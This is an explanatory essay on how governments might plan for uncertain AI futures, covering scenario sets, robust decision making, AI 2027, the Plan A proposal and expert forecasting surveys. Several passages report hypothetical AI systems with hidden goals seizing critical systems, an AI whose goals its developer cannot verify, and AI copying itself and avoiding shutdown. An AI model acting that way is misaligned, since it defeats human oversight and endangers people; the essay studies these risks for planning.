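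| | Transformation Economy | AI displaces a large share of cognitive workers, and most of the profits go overseas |
| AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off | The United States and China race, and AI systems with hidden goals gain control over critical systems |

Even in Slow Burn, which has the lowest possible score for capability, AI systems write nearly all software by 2030. Open Frontier has the same score, but AI does much more damage there because anyone can download and modify models almost as good as the best commercial ones. So an official who knew exactly how capable AI would be in 2030 would still not know how much harm to expect.

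Suppose a department plans to retrain clerical workers who have lost their jobs to AI. In Augmented Growth the programme works well, since there are many new jobs to train for. In Slow Burn it has fewer people to help, though those who lose their jobs often have to accept much lower pay. In Transformation Economy it largely fails, because companies no longer need people for most of the office work it teaches. The state may also struggle to collect tax on profits made abroad. The department might therefore start with a modest programme and agree in advance to move the money into income support if, for example, the share of trainees who find work falls sharply. It can do this without deciding which scenario is most likely.

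One limit of the scenarios is that they leave out any UK policy response but include responses by other governments. The Augmented Growth scenario depends on Britain's allies agreeing on safety standards, so a British official has to guess how much of that agreement would happen without British help. The office also generally assumes that more capable AI will be used more. It acknowledges that law, cost, public distrust or shortages of computing power could keep adoption low even if capability is high, but it doesn't explore that combination at length in any of the five scenarios.

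The office doesn't entirely avoid judging likelihood either. Its key findings say it expects a few large companies to keep control of the most advanced AI until 2030, but in the Open Frontier scenario they lose it. The office evidently considers that scenario one of the less likely ones, and it might help officials to know this.

The short outlooks to 2040 contain useful warnings. After a slow decade, for instance, a sudden breakthrough could catch institutions off guard, or China could overtake the United States. But the outlooks are too brief to test a decision whose results will mostly come after 2030, such as building power stations or reforming pensions.

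### Two other sets

In the OECD's four scenarios, progress in AI capabilities stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Policymakers can fairly easily compare a new AI system with these scenarios and see which one the world seems to be following. The OECD also allows for progress more or less stopping, whereas the British office assumes that capabilities will keep increasing in every scenario. But because the OECD's scenarios differ only in speed, they can't distinguish between worlds like Slow Burn and Open Frontier, where equally capable systems have very different effects.

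Özcan, Juijn and colleagues developed five scenarios in *Advanced AI* (2025) for the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI that automates its own research brings fast progress or development is gradual, and in whether one actor dominates or several compete. In Plateau, AI reaches technical limits and becomes a set of useful but narrow tools. In Big AI, a few companies sell capable AI agents and gain great power over the economy. The other three are Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. Each scenario has two endings. In Plateau, for example, the last big training run may give disappointing results, after which cheap AI spreads peacefully, or impressive ones, after which criminals obtain a powerful open model.

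The method behind them resembles the British one on a larger scale. As the Centre for Future Generations explains, the team listed 25 factors, kept nine, and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold. Nine questions allow 2⁹, or 512, combinations. The team rejected those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten types, and revised them after comments from 20 experts. At first they assumed an AI arms race would lead to open conflict. Some experts thought a long, tense rivalry was also possible, so the Arms Race scenario now has an ending for each outcome.

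These eliminations involve judgements about the world. The team ruled out a US-China arms race unless AI can already automate AI research, because they thought governments wouldn't otherwise treat AI as a security priority. That is debatable, since governments have raced for technologies with much smaller military benefits. The team also left out futures where powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. They say they did this to keep the set small and useful to policymakers, not because such futures are unlikely. A minister who tested a ban on open models against these scenarios would therefore tend to see the ban as better than it might be.

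The two teams also treat jobs differently. CFG dropped job loss from its core list because it considers job loss mostly a consequence of how autonomous AI systems are. The British office made jobs a separate uncertainty and, in the same year, wrote two scenarios with equally capable AI but very different levels of displacement. The British choice seems better for planning labour policy, while CFG's may be better for planning security policy, where the important differences between scenarios don't concern jobs.

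Similar conclusions from several sets of scenarios are weaker evidence than they seem, because the sets share sources. CFG's team took encouragement from the first British set while working on their own set, and used computing estimates from the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit that writes detailed AI scenarios. Two of the project's researchers were also among CFG's 20 experts.

### Robust decision making

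Planners who have a set of scenarios still need a way to choose a policy. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, researchers at RAND, proposed one called robust decision making in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). In a conventional analysis, experts agree on the probabilities of different futures, and analysts then calculate which policy has the highest expected value. In robust decision making, analysts start with a policy instead of probabilities. They run it through a computer model of hundreds or even millions of futures and look for the conditions under which it fails. They then change the policy to deal with those failures and run it again.

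At the end, the decision-makers have a small number of policies and a description of the conditions under which each would fail. Only then do they need to consider probabilities, by asking whether the conditions that would make a policy fail are likely enough to justify choosing another. This is much easier than estimating how likely every future is.

Lempert, Popper and Bankes tried this on economic growth and pollution over the 21st century. Policies fixed at the start did well in some futures and badly in others. An adaptive policy, which set near-term targets but relaxed them if they cost too much, did acceptably well over a wider range of futures. This makes sense because a policy that can change depends less on a correct prediction. But someone has to notice the relevant event in time and then change the policy.

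The method is harder to apply to AI than to pollution. Economists and climate scientists have models, however crude, of how growth, technology and emissions affect one another, but no accepted model connects a licensing law for AI companies to the probability of a catastrophe. Planners can still use the reasoning, but they usually have to rely on their own judgement where Lempert and his colleagues used a computer model.

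### An invented example

In this invented example, a government can wait, prepare in steps, or restrict AI development now, while AI progress may slow, continue or take off. The table gives the value of each option in each scenario on an arbitrary scale, with its regret in brackets. Regret is how far an option's value falls below that of the best option in the same scenario.

| Option | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress takes off | Largest regret |
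|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 (0) | 5 (2) | −20 (25) | 25 |
| Prepare in steps | 7 (3) | 7 (0) | 0 (5) | 5 |
| Restrict now | 0 (10) | 5 (2) | 5 (0) | 10 |

Waiting is best if progress slows, because the government spends nothing on unneeded precautions, but it is disastrous if AI takes off. Restriction is the safest option in a take-off but gives up most of the benefits of AI if progress is slower. Preparing in steps is best in only one scenario, but it is never more than 5 points behind the best option in the others. A government that wants to minimize its largest possible regret will therefore prepare in steps.

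Now bring the probabilities back. Let *p* be the probability of a take-off, and split the rest evenly between the other two scenarios. The expected values are

wait: 7.5 − 27.5*p*

prepare in steps: 7 − 7*p*

restrict now: 2.5 + 2.5*p*

Preparing in steps has the highest expected value if *p*, the chance of a take-off, is between about 2.4 and 47 percent. Waiting is best below that range, and restriction is best above it. Two advisers who put *p* at 5 percent and 40 percent should therefore both recommend preparing in steps, without having to agree on a forecast.

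These limits depend somewhat on dividing the remaining probability evenly between a slowdown and continued progress. If all of it goes to a slowdown, waiting is best up to a takeoff probability of about 13 percent. If all of it goes to continued progress, restriction is best from about 29 percent. Between 13 and 29 percent, preparing in steps has the highest expected value however the remaining probability is divided.

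So the method still requires some forecast, though not a precise one. If someone thinks the chance of a take-off is one in a thousand, waiting has the better expected value, but under the rule of smallest regret the government should still prepare. The rule gives every scenario on the list full weight, whether its probability is 50 percent or 0.001 percent. This is a milder form of the problem that tiny probabilities pose for longtermists. The people who decide which scenarios are plausible enough to include therefore have much influence over the result.

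The choice also depends on the values in the table. If preparing in steps were worth −6 in a take-off instead of 0, its largest regret would be 11, and restriction would be the better choice by this measure. People who fear extinction might well lower the value that far or much further, because preparing in steps could be too slow. People who expect the state to abuse its power over AI would lower the values for restriction. Planners have to put all these concerns on one scale with jobs, medical advances and lives, which can bring back much of the disagreement they hoped to avoid.

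When options are ranked by their largest regret, adding one that nobody would choose can also change the order of the others. Suppose the government adds a fourth option, an immediate shutdown of all large AI projects, worth −20 if progress slows, 0 if it continues and 20 if AI takes off. The shutdown has a largest regret of 30, so the government rejects it. But it raises the best possible result in a take-off from 5 to 20, so the largest regret of preparing in steps rises to 20, while that of restriction rises to only 15. The government now prefers restriction to preparing in steps because of an option it has rejected. A lobbyist could exploit this by proposing extreme measures.

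The method can still be useful despite these problems. Analysts can calculate the 2.4 and 47 percent limits without using regret, and the limits may be more helpful than the rule because officials can use them to see exactly which disagreement would change the decision. If every adviser's estimate lies between the limits, officials can stop arguing about the date of AGI and spend the time on the values in the table.

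### A single detailed story

Some planners put most of their effort into working out one future in great detail. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, in which Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues (2025) set out their best guess about how superhuman AI might arrive. They wrote it one period at a time, from the near future through to an ending, then scrapped the draft and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants played governments and companies, to work out how each side would respond, and more than 100 people commented.

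The AI Futures Project supported *AI 2027* with separate forecasts of how many AI chips companies would make, when an AI system would become a superhuman programmer, and how quickly such a system could lead to superintelligence. *AI 2027* is therefore much closer to a forecast than the British scenarios are, and its accuracy is a separate matter from its usefulness for testing plans.

In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI agents to speed up its own research. By 2027 its Agent-4 system makes research 50 times faster, but the company can't tell whether Agent-4 shares its goals. A Chinese rival is two months behind, so OpenBrain may lose the race if it stops, but it may lose control of the system if it carries on. In one ending it carries on, and AI eventually kills everyone. In the other it goes back to a safer design just in time. The team added the second ending to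 show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point, but did not recommend it as a strategy.

A story like this can show connections that a table of factors leaves out, such as why a company that sincerely worries about safety might still keep going, and at what point a government could step in. The British authors can state that companies are in an arms race and neglecting safety without having to show each decision that leads there.

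Detail makes a story more convincing but less likely. If a story has ten essential steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole story has a chance of about 11 percent. Yet people tend to judge an event more likely when they can easily picture it. This matters much more if they build a plan around the story than if they use it only to test one.

### Scenario scrutiny

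The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, also uses detailed stories to test particular policies. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks anyone with a proposal to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. At each stage the writer has to say what happens next and check whether every government and company is acting in its own interests. If no such story is possible, the proposal probably has a serious flaw.

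Their discussion of retraining is an example. Many people suggest retraining as an answer to AI because workers moved into new jobs after earlier waves of automation. In a scenario where AI can do all office work as well as people can, former office workers could move into manual jobs, but it is unclear whether there would be enough of them, or how soon automated researchers would develop robots that could do those jobs too. The proposal relies on an analogy with earlier machines, which could do the old jobs but not the new ones. The scenario shows that this analogy may fail, because AI might be able to do both.

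The team changed one of their plans in this way. They wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had a superhuman AI programmer. While writing the story, they realised that neither country would trust the other without technology to check compliance, and that much of this technology didn't exist. They went back to an earlier point in the story and added a crash programme to develop it. That programme became one of their present priorities.

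But the result of a test depends on the scenario behind it. The team place a law on AI companies' liability in the world of *AI 2027* and conclude that it would do little, because by the time Agent-4 exists, the threat of a lawsuit can't stop a race between two superpowers. In a world where the main danger is that criminals misuse AI products, the same law might work very well, because courts would still be there to make companies pay. The team accept this but argue that it is still useful to find out which future a policy depends on, and they don't expect every modest measure to solve the whole problem.

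Another difficulty, raised by a reader of their post, is that political leaders may act out of pride or anger instead of their country's interests, so a story in which every government behaves rationally may leave out the most dangerous moments. The team allow irrational behaviour as long as the writer explains it. But a writer who can explain any move by someone's temperament can make almost any policy work in the story.

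Scenario scrutiny tests and improves one plan, whereas scenario planning uses several scenarios to explore a range of possibilities. The team recognise the need for both. They warn that writers can become too attached to their own scenario and advise them to choose policies that would also work in many other plausible ones.

### Backcasting and Plan A

A planner can also start with a future that people want and work backwards to the present, asking at each step what would have to be true shortly before. The Canadian researcher John Robinson named this method backcasting in 1982, when he proposed it for energy policy. For example, if independent inspectors are to check every large AI training run in 2040, governments might need a treaty by 2035, and engineers might need reliable monitoring equipment by 2030, so research on the equipment would have to start now. Backcasting shows what the desired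 future would require, and sometimes that it is already too late to achieve it, but gives no reason to think that future will happen.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project released on 9 July 2026, is a related kind of normative scenario. In their announcement, *AI 2040*, the team call it a recommendation, not a prediction. It describes how American and Chinese leaders could delay superintelligence until 2040, which the team believe would otherwise arrive in 2030. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough for the world to get ready.

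Plan A's story runs forwards from the present, so strictly speaking it isn't backcasting. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, explains the rules in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on Astral Codex Ten. The United States makes only good decisions, while everyone else behaves realistically, and other countries try to cheat when they have a reason to. This lets the team ask what the best American policy would achieve against believable opposition.

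In the story, AI dominates the American presidential election of 2028. The next president, alarmed by a series of incidents, concludes that the United States can't slow down alone without giving China the lead, and offers China a joint system of control. The two countries first take charge of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies can design such chips and only a few factories can make them. Next they track down existing chips. Most are in data centres too big to hide easily, and the two countries use sales records to look for the rest. The team estimate that the search would locate 98.5 percent of them. Finally they move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country's inspectors can see what the other is doing.

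AI development then continues slowly and in the open. Companies and governments share their safety research, and citizens receive a growing payment from the wealth that AI creates. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds an important stage, an almost complete pause in AI's cognitive progress around 2035, when AI matches the best human experts at almost all tasks. Researchers use the years that follow to make sure that more powerful systems will be safe, and in 2040 people hand control to superintelligent AI.

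Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes the plan's central claim as conditional: if superintelligence is coming soon, governments need a treaty on computing power, because voluntary promises from companies won't be enough. The rest of the plan mostly follows from this claim.

*AI 2040 forecast explained*, a summary by the Japanese company Timewell, lists four other plans the team consider. The United States could sabotage China's AI projects (Plan B), use some of its lead to improve safety (Plan C), race at full speed (Plan D), or join an indefinite worldwide halt (Plan S). The team consider Plan D the most likely, with a probability of 25 to 50 percent.

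The team has three reasons for preferring Plan A to a much longer delay. Treaties tend to break down, as the nuclear arms agreements between the United States and Russia eventually did. A country might hide the remaining 1.5 percent of its chips and use them to build dangerous AI, which the team thinks would take somewhat more than ten years. And as chips and methods improve, someone could eventually train a dangerous system with equipment small enough to escape inspection. The team therefore wants to use the time the agreement gains before it runs out.

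### Objections to Plan A

Many critics of Plan A reject its premise that superintelligence is coming soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, reports that this is the loudest objection. He disagrees with it, but accepts that anyone who holds this view should oppose the plan. *Executive summary*, a generally favourable account on Substack, criticises the Plan A team for saying little about what happens if AI progresses more slowly than they expect.

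Plan A is therefore far from a robust policy. In a world like Slow Burn, governments would have built an intrusive inspection system and delayed useful technology to prevent something that wasn't about to happen. The team could reply that nobody would adopt the plan in that world, since in their story a series of frightening incidents comes first. That is fair, but the plan then depends on clear warnings arriving in time to act on them.

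Others doubt that the two governments would make the deal. Alexander argues that China is behind in the race and would gain from a guaranteed tie. But the United States would then lose its lead, and several critics whom Mowshowitz discusses think it won't agree to that. They also think China won't accept being permanently behind. For a deal to happen, both governments would have to fear uncontrolled AI more than they fear each other. Mowshowitz points out that many agreements looked impossible until shortly before governments signed them, although many others that looked impossible never happened.

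The agreement would also have to last. In the discussion of Mowshowitz's article, someone writing on the team's behalf put the chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously weaken before 2040 at about 50 percent. The same person gave a secret project about a 10 percent chance of building AI better than the top human experts by then, partly because the project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that leading companies had before the deal. On these estimates, political breakdown is a much greater danger than undetected cheating, so better inspections alone wouldn't make the plan safe.

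A breakdown could leave the world worse off than if there had been no deal, because both countries would by then have more chips and better methods, and could resume the race from a much more advanced starting point. Mowshowitz notes that Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, is among those worried about such a build-up of computing power. As part of its answer, the team proposes that each country should be able to disable the other's newest data centres if the deal collapses, so that neither gains by leaving it. This might deter a government that calculates carefully, but it also gives both sides a reason to attack first if they think the deal is about to fail, which is a familiar worry about nuclear weapons.

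Richard Ngo, who advised the team while they wrote the plan, objects to its mix of hope and realism. A reader often can't tell whether an event is there because the team recommend it or because they think it would happen anyway. For example, the project's model has the world economy growing about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70 percent a year, even with strict limits on AI. Someone who finds this absurd may dismiss the whole plan, although the case for inspecting data centres doesn't depend on that forecast. The team have published a supplement that separates their hopes from their expectations, but many people will read only the story or a summary.

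One reader of the announcement noticed that it leaves out the serious political possibility that a government might take over the AI companies if it believed superintelligence was near and dangerous. The government has legal powers it could use, and the move might be popular with voters who distrust those companies. If a takeover is likely, a scenario in which the companies stay private may not be the best test of a treaty with China.

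Timewell reports that the team itself puts the chance of Plan A happening at only 3 to 15 percent. The plan can still be worth attempting if the alternatives are worse, but with odds this low, a government shouldn't prepare only for Plan A.

A government could instead adopt the parts that would also be useful in other futures. Research on ways to inspect data centres costs little compared with a treaty, and would help in Take-Off, Augmented Growth and any other world where countries need to check one another's promises about AI. A register of large collections of chips could also help governments respond to misuse. Compulsory relocation of those chips and a near-total pause are much more expensive if progress slows, so a government could keep them in reserve and decide beforehand which events would justify them.

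## The argument for narrowing the uncertainty with forecasts

In the invented example of a government choosing between waiting, preparing in steps and restricting AI, preparing in steps was best if the chance of a take-off was between about 2.4 and 47 percent. That result helps only a government with some reason to think the chance is in that range. A minister who accepts the values in the example and decides to wait is acting as though the chance were below 2.4 percent, even if she never mentions a number. Forecasters argue that since she can't avoid making this judgement, she should state it so that others can challenge it and later check it against events.

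They also think better estimates are worth obtaining. If the chance of a take-off is 30 percent, preparing in steps has an expected value of 4.9. A government that could find out beforehand whether AI would take off would restrict development if it would and wait if it wouldn't, which raises the expected value to 6.75. An imperfect indicator that moved the estimate to 60 percent a third of the time, and to 15 percent otherwise, would still add 0.4 points, because at 60 percent the government would switch to restriction. An indicator that could move the estimate only to 45 or 20 percent would add nothing, because the government would prepare in steps either way.

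*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* applies similar reasoning to real dangers. It argues that even modest gains in information, confined to the next one to five years, would save a very large number of lives in expectation. For questions that nobody can check for decades, it recommends reciprocal scoring, in which skilled forecasters earn rewards for predicting one another's estimates. The hope is that forecasters who can't confer will do best by working out the most defensible answer. But the method also rewards them for a mistake they all share.

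Stating a probability can also do harm. An official who reads "32 percent" in a briefing may not realise that the figure comes from a handful of people. Forecasts can also change what they predict. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's Law, which began as an observation about the number of transistors on a chip and became a target that the whole industry planned around. A widely believed forecast that AGI is near might attract investment and bring it nearer. These are good reasons to publish forecasts with their sources and ranges, but unstated guesses, which nobody can correct, also influence investors and ministers.

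### Surveys, platforms, models and trends

The simplest method is to ask the people who build AI. In surveys by AI Impacts, an American research group, some researchers name the year by which an event has a 50 percent chance of happening, and others give the probability that it will happen by a given year. AI Impacts then fits a curve to each person's answers and combines the curves. AI researchers know the technology, but few have practised forecasting, and people who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to enter the field.

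Separate surveys also can't show whether experts changed their minds or different experts responded. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an American nonprofit, therefore surveys a standing panel of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the first three rounds, in which the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote more than 460,000 words to explain their answers. FRI also asks the same questions of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events over short periods.

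Forecasting platforms let a much larger group take part. Metaculus collects probabilities from its users and scores them in a way that rewards people for reporting what they believe. On prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay, say, a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30 percent. Both react to news much faster than surveys do. Markets work badly for distant events, though, because they tie up traders' money. Someone who can earn 5 percent a year elsewhere should pay only about 36 cents today for a dollar that arrives in 2047, even if the dollar is certain.

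Compute-based models estimate when companies will be able to afford enough computation to train a human-level system. The best-known one, Biological Anchors, which Ajeya Cotra built for Open Philanthropy in 2020, starts with an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs. Cotra used it to guess how much computation a machine would need during training, then projected hardware prices, spending and the efficiency of algorithms to find when companies could afford that much. Her median date was about 2050. According to Sarma and colleagues, analyses with more recent data give a central estimate around 2030.

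Estimates of the brain's computation differ by several orders of magnitude. The faster computing power grows, the less this disagreement affects the forecast date. The computation used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At that pace, a thousandfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by only four or five years. If growth slowed to 50 percent a year because companies couldn't keep increasing their spending, the same error would move it by 17 years. The model also assumes that a machine with as much computation as a brain would have comparable abilities, which nobody has shown.

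Tom Davidson's 2023 model adds a feedback loop in which AI systems take over part of AI research, which speeds up their own improvement. Under many sets of assumptions, the period between AI that helps researchers slightly and AI that can replace them lasts only a few years. The result depends mostly on how quickly research can be automated, which is about as uncertain as the brain estimate.

The last method is to extend a trend. In the 1995 first edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and correctly projected that a program would overtake the human champion in 1997. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that forecasts of machine intelligence have done worse partly because no rating measures progress towards it.

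METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has proposed such a measure, called the time horizon. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes in half of its attempts. Between 2019 and 2025 it doubled about every seven months. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (May 2026) put the best system it had tested at 16 hours or more. Reaching tasks that take a person a working month, about 160 hours, would require 3.3 more doublings from 16 hours. Counting from the test in March 2026, AI would get there in early 2028 at the old pace. It would get there in spring 2027 if the time horizon doubled every four months, which is close to the UK AI Security Institute's (May 2026) estimate in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks,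 so nobody can yet check which pace AI is following.

### Current timelines

The latest figures from three of these sources differ by almost 90 years, mostly because they refer to different events. The panel's figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), and the Metaculus figures come from its list of AGI questions as of late July 2026.

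| Source | Event | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, spring 2026 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
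| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |

The panel's dates are less optimistic than they look. The median expert gives an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 is the midpoint only of the futures in which that happens. Half of 80 percent is 40 percent, so the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40 percent, and the date at which it reaches 50 percent must be later. (This is approximate, because the median answers to two questions needn't come from the same person.)

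Metaculus needs questions that can be settled without argument. Its question on weakly general AI requires a single system to pass a short list of tests, including one on an old video game. The harder question adds a robotic task, assembling a model car. A system could pass either list and still be unable to do many professional jobs. Sarma and colleagues think the need for such exact tests probably makes forecasting platforms' dates earlier than those of surveys with broader definitions.

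Most estimates have moved closer to the present. The AI Impacts median for machines that outperform humans at every task fell from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023, and the Metaculus median for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues treat this agreement between methods as a strong signal. It is weaker than it would be if the methods were independent, because forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, as Sarma and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere, and all of these groups saw the same impressive models released.

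Some forecasters have moved the other way. In late 2025 Kokotajlo, the lead writer of *AI 2027*, changed his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described AGI as a decade away. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its timelines had become slightly shorter again. Its forecast is for an Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. This is a much narrower event than AGI. The original version of the project's model also relied on METR's time horizons to estimate when it would happen, so doubts about that measure affect the forecast too.

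### How wording changes the answer

Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap between 2047 and 2116 partly to the time companies need to adopt new technology. This is hard to accept because the AI Impacts survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both questions. An occupation also consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation, and full automation should be possible no later than the first milestone. Respondents evidently pictured something different when they read "occupation" instead of "task", so neither date should carry much weight without the other.

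Survey estimates also depend on how the question is framed. Sarma and colleagues report that different framings of the same definition can shift the estimate by 10 to 15 years, about as much as it changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Planners should check that two surveys used the same framing before comparing them.

FRI's panel had trouble with wording too. One early question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that even the slow scenario described near-AGI. Respondents who expected much less could still choose "slow" as the closest match, but the results would then group them with people who expected near-AGI in five years.

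The same question also asked what percentage of panelists would later choose each scenario as the best description of events. That percentage can differ from the scenario's probability. A panelist who is certain that progress will be slow may still expect 20 percent of colleagues to call it moderate, which a careless reader would report as a 20 percent chance of moderate progress. The comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute revised its report after readers pointed out this mistake.

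### Making a distant question tractable

A question such as "Will AI be a disaster?" can't be scored, so forecasters first have to replace it with one that somebody could eventually settle. FRI asked whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. This question leaves out many terrible futures, including a locked-in tyranny, but everyone who answers it is at least estimating the same thing.

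A forecaster can next split the question of how likely extinction is, by estimating the chance of some earlier event and then the chance of extinction with and without it. People who disagree about the final number can then see whether they disagree about how likely the earlier event is or about what would follow. But people don't always divide a problem in the same way, and a question that is central to one person may not appear in another's thinking at all. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* therefore recommends trying out the structure of somebody else's reasoning with your own probabilities.

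McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a way to find such intermediate events. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person gave a probability of extinction from AI by 2100, then named events with at least a 10 percent chance of happening that would substantially change that probability. The team offered $1,000 for questions that proved to be among the most valuable, and turned the suggestions into 75 precise forecasting questions.

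Eight superforecasters answered all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. The team used these answers, and rankings by colleagues who knew the experts' views well, to choose a shorter list for a careful survey. For each question, a person estimated how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. The team used these estimates to calculate the question's value of information, which is how much the person would expect to learn about extinction from the answer. A question usually scores low if the event would greatly change the person's estimate of extinction risk but almost certainly won't happen, or if the event is likely but wouldn't change that estimate.

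For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, another forecasting platform. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = 0.025). This is encouraging, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to the platforms, whose users choose questions for interest rather than for how informative they are about extinction.

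Even the best questions leave most of the uncertainty unresolved. The question the superforecasters favoured most was whether, by 2050, AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people and the world would fail to respond effectively. On average, learning the answer would remove 6.3 percent of their uncertainty about extinction, compared with 0.28 percent for the best of the popular questions.

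Several indicators together can be more informative than one alone. Seven of the superforecasters considered every combination of answers to four leading questions. Their average probability of extinction was 0.94 percent, which would rise to 10 percent if all four alarming events happened and fall to about 0.3 percent if none did. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) now invites the public to make the same kind of forecast, pairing each of four FRI indicators with the extinction question.

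### One indicator, worked through

Of the questions due by 2030, the one both groups rated most informative was whether AI systems will shut a large number of people out of ordinary life in some country. For example, AI systems might stop at least 5 percent of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or restrict the movement of more than 3 percent of residents for three months.

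Call this event *C* and extinction by 2100 *U*. The experts in the survey, all of whom were worried about AI, gave *U* an average probability of 17 percent and *C* an average of 37 percent. They thought that *C* would make extinction 1.9 times as likely, so their probability would rise to 1.9 × 17, or about 32 percent. If *C* doesn't happen, the probability must fall, because the two cases have to average out to the 17 percent they started with:

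0.17 = 0.37 × 0.32 + 0.63 × *P*(*U* if not *C*)

This gives about 8 percent. The answer to one question in 2030 should therefore leave these experts at either 32 or 8 percent, a fourfold difference. By Bayes' theorem, the factor of 1.9 also equals the probability of *C* in the futures that end in extinction, divided by its overall probability. So the experts must believe that about 70 percent of the futures that end in extinction include this warning by 2030.

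The same calculation fails for the superforecasters. They gave extinction a 0.25 percent chance and *C* a 16 percent chance, and on average they thought *C* would make extinction 13.4 times as likely. Their probability of extinction would therefore rise to 3.4 percent if *C* happened. But 16 percent of 3.4 percent is more than 0.25 percent, so the probability without *C* would have to be negative. The cause is one superforecaster who gave *C* only a 0.5 percent chance but would raise the probability of extinction a hundredfold if it happened. The other seven would, on average, hardly change their probability.

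| | Extinction by 2100 | Chance of *C* by 2030 | Extinction if *C* happens | Extinction if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned experts, on average | 17% | 37% | 32% | 8% |
| The unusual superforecaster | 0.1% | 0.5% | 10% | 0.05% |

The second row is consistent and shows how the team scored the question. They measured the uncertainty in a probability *p* by its entropy, −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). For this superforecaster, the entropy is 0.0114 before the answer and 0.0085 on average afterwards, a fall of 25 percent. The mean fall across all eight superforecasters was 3.6 percent, nearly all of it due to this person.

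Averaging also inflates the experts' result. A person who held all the average opinions in the first row would lose about 10 percent of their uncertainty on learning the answer. McCaslin and colleagues calculated the figure for each expert separately and found a mean of only 1.3 percent. Only five experts answered this question, and no difference between questions in the careful survey was statistically significant. The method for finding indicators looks promising, but the ranking of these indicators isn't reliable enough to base a policy on.

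These are also predictions about the forecasters' own future opinions. Someone who expects to be much more worried after a certain event may find reasons not to be when it happens. The team suggests that later research could check this once the questions start to resolve in 2030.

### Bringing opponents together

In April and May 2023, FRI ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would settle the matter. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* describes the project, which had 22 participants. The concerned group, all specialists, gave a median 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, most of them superforecasters, gave 0.12 percent. The two groups discussed the arguments at length and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would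 change somebody's mind.

Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the strongest cruxes was whether, before 2030, independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would worry more if this happened, and the concerned group would worry less if several more years of progress passed without it. But the participants' answers implied that resolving this question would narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

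The discussions did clarify what kind of evidence each side wanted. Theoretical arguments generally failed to persuade the sceptics, who would change their minds if they saw AI doing real harm or showing dangerous abilities. The concerned group cared more about whether researchers were learning to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The groups were much closer when asked about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median 30 percent chance that AI would have severe effects in that time, such as extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery, and the concerned group gave 40 percent. Much of the dispute is therefore about when the danger will arrive, which a government might reasonably treat as a different problem from whether AI is dangerous.

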